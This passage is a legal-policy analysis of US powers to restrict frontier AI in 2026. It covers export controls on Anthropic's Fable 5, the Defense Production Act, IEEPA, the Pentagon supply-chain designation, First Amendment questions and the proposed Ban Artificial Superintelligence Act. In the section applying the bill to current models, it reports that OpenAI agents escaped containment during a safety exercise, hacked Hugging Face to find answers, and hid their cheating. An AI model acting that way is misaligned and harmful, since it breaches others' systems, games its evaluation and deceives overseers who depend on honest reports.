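Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, which showed more specifically why the order's breadth was a problem. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order applied equally to customers in Canada and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the letter also named no military-intelligence use that the models enabled. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

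A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic exported anything. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights and code stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and in a 2016 rule it explained that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if BIS already had that power.

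Commerce could respond that access lets a rival distill the model. The Harvard essay considers this argument weak because the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers another theory, under which a model's individual answer is controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. He calls the government's legal framework plausible on its face. However, the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

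Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government on June 23. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the authority granted by ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit was filed.

### Whether the same tool could stop a training run

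The June 12 order limited who could receive or use two finished models, and did not restrict training. Anthropic employees who were U.S. citizens or permanent residents could keep training the next model, and could use Mythos 5 to help. The main effect on training would have come through lost sales, but the order lasted 18 days, which is too short for that to matter much.

A letter about the weights of an unfinished model would come closer, and its legal basis would be stronger. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export law, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving an employee direct access to them is probably a release. Companies save unfinished weights as checkpoints throughout a run. If BIS informed a company that it needed a license to share those weights with foreign persons, its foreign engineers would have to stop handling them that day, and the company could not move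 them to a data center abroad. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading of the June letter could even cover foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure.

Such a letter might halt a training run for days or weeks at a company that relied heavily on foreign staff, while managers reassigned the work. Losing a few people can matter a great deal if, as Barnett thinks, relatively few researchers can advance the frontier. Rozenshtein points out that the rule could bar some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model. He thinks that in the longer term it would make foreign talent very hard to recruit and threaten America's lead.

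But deemed-export rules can't forbid the run itself. A team of citizens and permanent residents could lawfully continue it, however large the run or dangerous the model. To enforce the rules, BIS would also have to know about the run, and export law doesn't require developers to routinely notify it of domestic training. A government that used these rules to stop training for safety reasons would be restricting people by nationality, which has little to do with whether the model is safe.

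### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order that promised a voluntary approach. He had pulled an earlier draft on May 21, reportedly because he worried that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). That draft would have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release, whereas the final order asks for up to 30.

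Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bases the designation of "covered frontier models" on classified tests of their hacking ability rather than on training compute. The director of the National Security Agency makes the designation. Developers may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and choose those partners together with officials, and general release can come after the partners have access.

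The executive order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing for "the development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. Critics across the political spectrum argued that the Fable order broke this promise. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, calls it the preclearance regime that the president had disclaimed. The legal conflict is smaller than the political one, because this statement limits only that section and the executive order preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Companies still had good reason to doubt that the program was voluntary, because Anthropic had given officials a preview of its model before release and Commerce restricted the model anyway.

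OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two weeks after Lutnick's letter. It had planned a general release, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose participation it disclosed to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

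The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but refused to publish it. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents, along with records identifying the framework's legal authority, and then sued. On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the records include a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

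In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The administration now sets the standards that models must meet, decides who gets early access, and determines when the public can use them. The Fable order acts as a threat to any company that declines to take part. Conner worries most about abuse, since an administration working in secret could favor a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested. He adds in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers or whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

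The argument is convincing for the June and July releases. Two leading developers waited for official approval, and Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The framework that followed is harder to judge because so little about it is public. Nothing disclosed so far requires permission to begin or continue a training run. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants Congress to grant that power explicitly, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

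### Whether the order helped Chinese developers

The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on companies choosing to cooperate with Washington. An American developer may therefore have to delay a release while a Chinese competitor publishes a similar model.

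William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls cost American companies revenue and encourage foreign buyers to find or build alternatives. He lists night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption among the earlier examples. But he also thinks overly loose controls will let technology reach China and Russia, and he sees no clearly right level between the two.

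Michael Aaron Cody goes further in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus, arguing that the order did little for security because GPT-5.5 remained available. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. An earlier Mythos model had succeeded more often, but a determined attacker could have tried GPT-5.5 more times. Anthropic's finding about Kimi K2.7 supports the same argument, at least for the behavior in Amazon's report. Washington could have restricted GPT-5.5 with another letter, but it could not recall Kimi's published weights.

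Cody also compares the order to the failed attempts in the 1990s to contain encryption software, arguing that a trained model is a file anyone can send in seconds. That comparison fits open-weight models better than Fable 5, whose weights never left Anthropic's control. The order made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide within hours, but similar abilities remained available because other developers' models had them too.

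There is less evidence that customers moved to Chinese models because of the order. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the startup Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, and that Coinbase and Shopify had deployed models such as Qwen 3, Kimi 2.7 and GLM 5.2. The report attributes these moves to cost. A company that lost Fable 5 in June could still switch to an older Claude model or to GPT-5.5, and Cody thinks OpenAI was the one that gained. The order gave customers a new reason to want a model that no government can switch off, but none of these companies cited that reason.

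## Emergency and procurement powers and their constitutional limits

Export law controls who may handle a model and where it may go, so Commerce's June 2026 approach could delay a training run but not forbid it. To halt a run without a new law, a president would have to turn to older statutes, most likely the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. The government can also use its purchasing power, as the Pentagon did when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. None of these powers clearly authorizes an order to stop a domestic run, but one clause of the Defense Production Act comes close enough that a president could perhaps interrupt a run for days or weeks before a court ruled.

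### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War, and most of it expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense. The latest renewal, in a stopgap spending bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The bill became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In early December the Act is still in force, but only for a few more days unless Congress extends it again.

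Title I of the Defense Production Act contains its powers to compel companies. The president can require that a defense contract "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this power the Act's workhorse, which agencies regularly use to buy goods and services, including software. An AI company that received a priority order would have to serve the government first.

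A priority order could slow a training run only if it was large enough to take up the company's chips, and the government would have to pay for using them. Anthropic spends about $10 billion a quarter on compute, mostly for research and development, so such an order could cost the government more than $6 billion a quarter. Congress would have to provide the money, and the stopgap law bars the Pentagon from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026.

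The allocation power goes further, letting the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever terms he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. A data center is a facility, and renting out computing is a service. Under Commerce's regulations implementing the Act, a type of allocation order called a directive can require a company to stop producing an item, stop using a facility, or divert the facility to another purpose. Read literally, these provisions would let the president order a data center's operator to stop a training run and use the facility for cyber defense instead.

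A precedent dates from the Second World War, when the government had a similarly worded allocation power. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close to free their miners and equipment for mining copper and other metals needed for the war. Under the DPA itself, the government rationed aluminum and copper during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Otherwise, presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites.

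Allocation is a tool for shortages, however, so it is poorly suited to a halt on safety grounds. Commerce's regulations reserve it for cases in which priority orders cannot meet a defense need or would badly disrupt the economy. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) adds that the president must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that the government can't meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Officials could perhaps show that computing for cyber defense was scarce. They could also point out that the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a model with strong hacking abilities might endanger. But proving that a model is dangerous would not prove a shortage, and a judge might well see a claimed shortage as a pretext.

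A company that received such an order would probably obey it and sue, since willful disobedience is a crime. Rozenshtein expected the same of Anthropic if the Pentagon used Title I, and noted that courts can sometimes block an order within days. The training run would be paused in the meantime, but the company would lose little completed work because developers save checkpoints.

Congress may narrow Title I. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 but confine priority powers to natural disasters, public health emergencies and national emergencies that the president has declared. This limit would be modest, because a president can declare a national emergency without Congress's approval.

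The Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in 2026, but its aim was to use the company's models more widely. Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, and officials threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted their terms by that Friday, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

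The legality of the threat depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause slightly favored the government. The government's case would have been weaker if it had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and Commerce's regulations by default let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply. Retraining would also have meant ordering a training run rather than stopping one. The administration never tested either theory. By the end of the week it had apparently dropped the DPA threat, according to an analysis in Lawfare, and chosen the supply-chain designation instead.

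### The 2023 reporting rule

The government has applied the Defense Production Act directly to training runs only to collect information. Title VII of the Act lets the president demand reports from companies. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies that were training such a model, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

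In September 2024, Commerce proposed a regulation to collect these reports quarterly. Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce never finished the regulation. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans had called the reporting requirement overreach, although it was far milder than the compulsion Hegseth later threatened.

A future president could restore the reporting duty by executive order as long as the Defense Production Act was in force. The government would then know about large training runs while they were in progress, which it often doesn't now. The old threshold would miss most of the Claude models of 2026, so a new order would need a lower one or a different test. Officials would still need some other power to stop a run that alarmed them.

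Title VII also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. This provision is one of the few that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It could help frontier developers that wanted to slow down together but feared that regulators would treat their agreement as a cartel, though it cannot bind a company that refuses to join.

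### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property, including its use, but only if "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest" in it.

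This wording fits a foreign company's training run on American chips. If Moonshot rented a cluster in Virginia, the president could forbid the cloud provider from serving it. Biden's 2023 order also drew on IEEPA to direct Commerce to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 used the statute to ban American investment in some Chinese AI developers, based partly on the compute used to train their systems.

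IEEPA is poorly suited to restricting an American company's training run. The government could cite a foreign threat, such as Chinese theft of the weights, and could argue that foreign shareholders have an interest in the company's property. But most large American companies have foreign shareholders, so this reading would let a president who had declared an emergency shut down almost any of them.

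On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court made such broad readings harder to defend. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) held, six to three, that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs. The majority read the statute's nine verbs to cover measures for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). None of them involves raising revenue.

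Trump stretched the word "regulate" in IEEPA to cover tariffs, but a president who used the statute to halt a domestic training run could rely on "prohibit", which is also among its nine verbs. He would still have to stretch the requirement of a foreign interest, and the majority's description of the statute offers little support for that. The decision barely affects sanctions on foreign developers.

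An exemption in IEEPA may also protect published weights. The statute gives the president no power to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format or means of transmission. Its examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok partly because of this exemption. If a file of weights counts as informational material, the president can't use IEEPA to stop Americans from downloading Qwen or Kimi. This is unsettled because weights are information in the everyday sense but work more like a machine part than a film.

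The exemption would probably not protect a run in progress. The Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, has long excluded works not yet complete at the time of a transaction. Under that interpretation, a foreign developer renting American chips could not claim the exemption for an unfinished model.

### The supply-chain designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon turned to its power as a customer when its talks with Anthropic failed. A deadline passed on February 27 without agreement. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). Neither cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine noted in a law firm's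 advice to contractors, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026).

Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement could have stopped Anthropic's training. Amazon, which supplies computing to Anthropic, also sells cloud services to the military and would have had to drop one of the two customers. The formal designations that followed were much narrower.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, lets the head of any federal agency exclude a supplier from certain technology purchases, and its definition of the risk refers more broadly to "any person". A company challenges a § 3252 designation in an ordinary federal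 court, but a § 4713 designation directly in the appeals court in Washington, D.C. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and so far it has won one and lost the other.

A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation on March 26. In August the court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

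The Washington court was less receptive and declined on April 8 to pause the § 4713 designation, although the judges thought Anthropic would likely "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with a model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The judges asked whether the "black box" nature of AI models justified the designation, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation.

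On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

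The majority's reasoning could apply to any company that runs or updates the models it sells to the government. A model would pose less of this risk if the Pentagon held the weights on its own servers, so the ruling gives the military a reason to prefer models it can run without the developer.

A designation restricts what the government and some of its contractors buy. It gives the Pentagon no authority over Anthropic's chips, staff or research. In the California case, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and could write military software with it under a general license, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The pressure comes from lost contracts and from customers who want to avoid a dispute with the government. Anthropic still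 released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while the § 4713 designation was in effect, and its spending on computing kept growing.

To stop training by this route, the government would have to make cloud and chip companies choose between the AI developer and government business, as Hegseth first announced. Such a ban on all commerce with a company would go well beyond the purchases that either statute covers. The Lawfare analysis concluded in early March that even the designation exceeded the statute, but the Washington court later rejected that view for § 4713.

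### Acting without clear words from Congress

If no statute authorizes a halt, the president would have to rely on his own constitutional powers, and the leading case weighs against that. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to stop production. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. It held that the order amounted to lawmaking, which the Constitution gives to Congress, and that Truman's role as commander in chief did not entitle him to take over domestic industry.

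Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in that case. Jackson thought a president is strongest when acting with authorization from Congress and weakest when acting against its will, and that the outcome is uncertain when Congress has been silent. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power for labor disputes in 1947. A president who halted a training run today would be nearer the uncertain middle, because Congress has neither forbidden this nor enacted any of the bills that would allow it, such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

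A president today has less statutory authority for a seizure than Truman had. In 1952 the DPA let the president requisition property, although the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for doing so. Congress let that power expire in 1953. The Selective Service Act still allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but a developer would not have refused such an order merely by training a dangerous model.

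A president who does rely on a statute may run into the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Courts are especially skeptical when the agency finds a new power in an old law. An order to halt a training run could cost a leading company billions of dollars, and no president has used the Defense Production Act to stop research because it was dangerous.

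In the tariff ruling, only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied the doctrine, and they wrote that emergency statutes are no exception to it. Justice Kagan and two others reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Six justices might therefore reject a strained reading of the DPA without agreeing on why. The government's best reply is that Congress wrote the DPA to let presidents direct the economy, as Rozenshtein concedes. That reply is convincing for priority orders, plausible for diverting a data center to real defense work, and weak for a halt whose only purpose is to prevent a model from existing.

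### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This requirement would make some measures expensive but would not forbid them. If the government took over a company's chips for its own work, it would almost certainly have to pay.

An order that only stopped a company from using the chips for training would be different. The owners of the gold mines that the government ordered closed in 1942 sued for compensation, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court ruled against them because the government had not taken possession of the mines. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. In such cases, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

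Courts would likely uphold a pause on training under these precedents, because the company would keep its chips and could still use them to serve customers or rent them out. A permanent ban would give the company a stronger claim, though the hardware would still keep much of its value.

### Whether training is speech

The First Amendment might protect the act of training a model, the publication of its weights, or both. Most of the debate has concerned publication, starting from a case about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an export license to publish the human-readable source code, and he sued in 1995.

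In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. It found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas and that the license rule was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement of official permission before speaking. The rule gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and did not allow court review. The panel confined its decision to source code and did not decide whether the First Amendment protects the machine-readable version. The opinion is influential but not binding, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing could happen.

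The reasoning in *Bernstein* applies poorly to model weights, because people can't read billions of numbers as an argument. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) contends that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a rule against distributing a hazardous model targets what the weights do rather than what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such rules even for source code.

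Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, takes the other side. After the Fable order, he called for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are protected expression, noting that the technology is a large *language* model (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*). His argument is more persuasive for a model's answers, which people read, than for its weights.

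*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out these protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor must decide within a short, fixed period, go to court to defend a refusal, and bear the burden of proof. The court must then rule promptly. Applied to weights, these rules would prevent officials from blocking a model simply by never answering. They would also make the system more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech. However, the government would sometimes have to prove in court, quickly and perhaps with classified evidence, that a model is dangerous.

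Training is easier to restrict than publishing because a training run is a computation inside a data center and communicates nothing. A developer can reply that the First Amendment also protects the steps needed to produce speech. The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983 and has treated the creation of information as speech. Yet the government can usually enforce a rule about conduct that only incidentally burdens expression, if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to the message. A cap on training compute would probably meet that test because it applies regardless of what the model will say. A ban on training models that express certain opinions would almost certainly fail. Forcing Anthropic to train its objections to autonomous weapons out of Claude would raise a similar problem, since the government would arguably be compelling the company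 to express values it rejects.

A rule against downloading foreign weights would affect users as well as developers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda by mail. Users of Chinese open-weight models could invoke that right even if Moonshot or Alibaba had no constitutional rights abroad, but the users would have to show that weights are speech.

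The government's motive can also decide a case, whether or not weights or training are speech. Anthropic won in California because the court found that the Pentagon had punished the company for its public position. A company that had recently criticized the administration could make the same claim against an order halting only its training run. The claim would be harder to make against a limit that applied to every developer.

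## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make some kinds of AI development a crime, providing explicit authority to halt a training run. Today a president would have to rely on a broad reading of an old statute to do so. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23, but Congress has not passed it.

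### What the bill would prohibit

Under the bill, a system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors began with a broader version of the first definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

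The bill also covers systems far short of superintelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the text defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the ability to automate "the process of artificial intelligence research and development" or "greatly accelerate" it, and another is hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

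The Act would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of these traits. The ban on deployment includes internal use, so a company could not use an unreleased dangerous model to build its next one, which the European and Californian laws allow.

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. It would begin as soon as the bill became law, so a company in the middle of the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP example run would have to stop. It would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development, when officials could refuse the run, and get final approval before public release.

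The length of the pause is hard to predict. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, took a year to open and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If the new department also took two and a half years to issue its rules, and algorithms kept improving at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a run just under 10^25 FLOP at the end of the pause would match one of about 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The pause would probably slow that progress, but companies could still run small experiments unless the ban on precursor traits stopped them. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and issuing permissive rules, while a Senate that refused to confirm the department's leaders could prolong it.

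Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors' summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The summary doesn't define the phrase, which usually means forced dissolution. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from existing systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

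The department would have to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements banning superintelligence. The sponsors' summary also mentions export controls and coordination with allies. The domestic ban and pause do not depend on other countries' consent, so some critics think the bill would give China the lead.

### How the definitions apply to current models

In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The agents both hacked and deceived, and either would be enough for the precursor ban to apply. The incident would not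 prove that they were superintelligent, because it doesn't show that they could outperform people in most domains or overthrow humanity.

Less dramatic cases are harder to classify because the bill targets the *capacity* to deceive, and nearly any chatbot can write a convincing lie when a user asks for a sample scam email or plays a bluffing game with it. Read literally, the trait would cover language models that nobody considers a step toward superintelligence. A definition based on conduct would be narrower. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025, counts "scheming behavior" as a reportable incident. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists deceiving human operators and hiding true capabilities as examples. That wording would cover the OpenAI agents but not the scam email,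 though a conduct test would depend on detecting the behavior as it happens.

The first trait covers models that help write their successors' code. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the research group GovAI, cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

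A defendant could argue that this doesn't automate "the process" because the phrase means the whole process, and courts often resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The case would then depend on the words "greatly accelerate." In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's role in the research. Doubling the pace of a field is a great acceleration in the ordinary sense, so a frontier developer would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading.

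The main definition is also unclear because the sponsors' summary doesn't specify whose performance counts as human. If the standard is an average adult, a model could pass it in most academic subjects and still be unable to run a small business. If the standard is the best expert in each field, superintelligence is much further away. Hawley's bill defines superintelligence more narrowly, as a system that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban a system that can modify its own functions even if it meets no other criterion.

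Open-weight models raise a problem with the word "possess". Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same software vulnerabilities that led Washington to restrict Fable 5, so a prosecutor could argue that the Moonshot model has the hacking trait. Every American company with a copy on its servers would then risk prosecution. Large firms would presumably delete their copies, but private users might not.

Defendants would also challenge the law as unconstitutionally vague. A criminal statute must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, but almost any improvement in AI "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits would be easier to defend than that general phrase, especially if the new department published tests for them.

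### The objection that the bill bans today's AI

Reason mainly objects that the bill would punish developers for what their systems could do rather than for harm they have done. It quotes the September press release, in which Sanders and Casar warned that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill bans both capabilities, so if the sponsors are right, it would outlaw the models that frontier companies already have.

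Its second objection is that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, and recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk. Since nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do, an executive who approved a large run would know that a banned trait might appear. The threat of prison could therefore deter runs that would have been lawful. Supporters of the bill might welcome that, since they want companies to prove a system safe before they build it.

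Casar had already responded to the general complaint in September, when, according to Roll Call, he said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. He also rejected voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance, saying this "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders argued that it is irresponsible to let industry leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control.

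These are good arguments for outside control, but they don't rebut the objection about wording. The sponsors' summary suggests a partial answer. It says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that companies could repair existing models instead of destroying them. Hacking ability would be difficult to remove, however, because finding and fixing bugs takes much of the same skill. Companies would also need a grace period, or they would be committing a crime while they made the repairs. If the sponsors intend to take the strongest current models out of use, their reference to medical breakthroughs applies only to weaker or more specialized systems.

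Some people who share the sponsors' fears also rejected the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, writes in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause, perhaps for years, may be necessary and that the country certainly needs an AI agency. He opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral.

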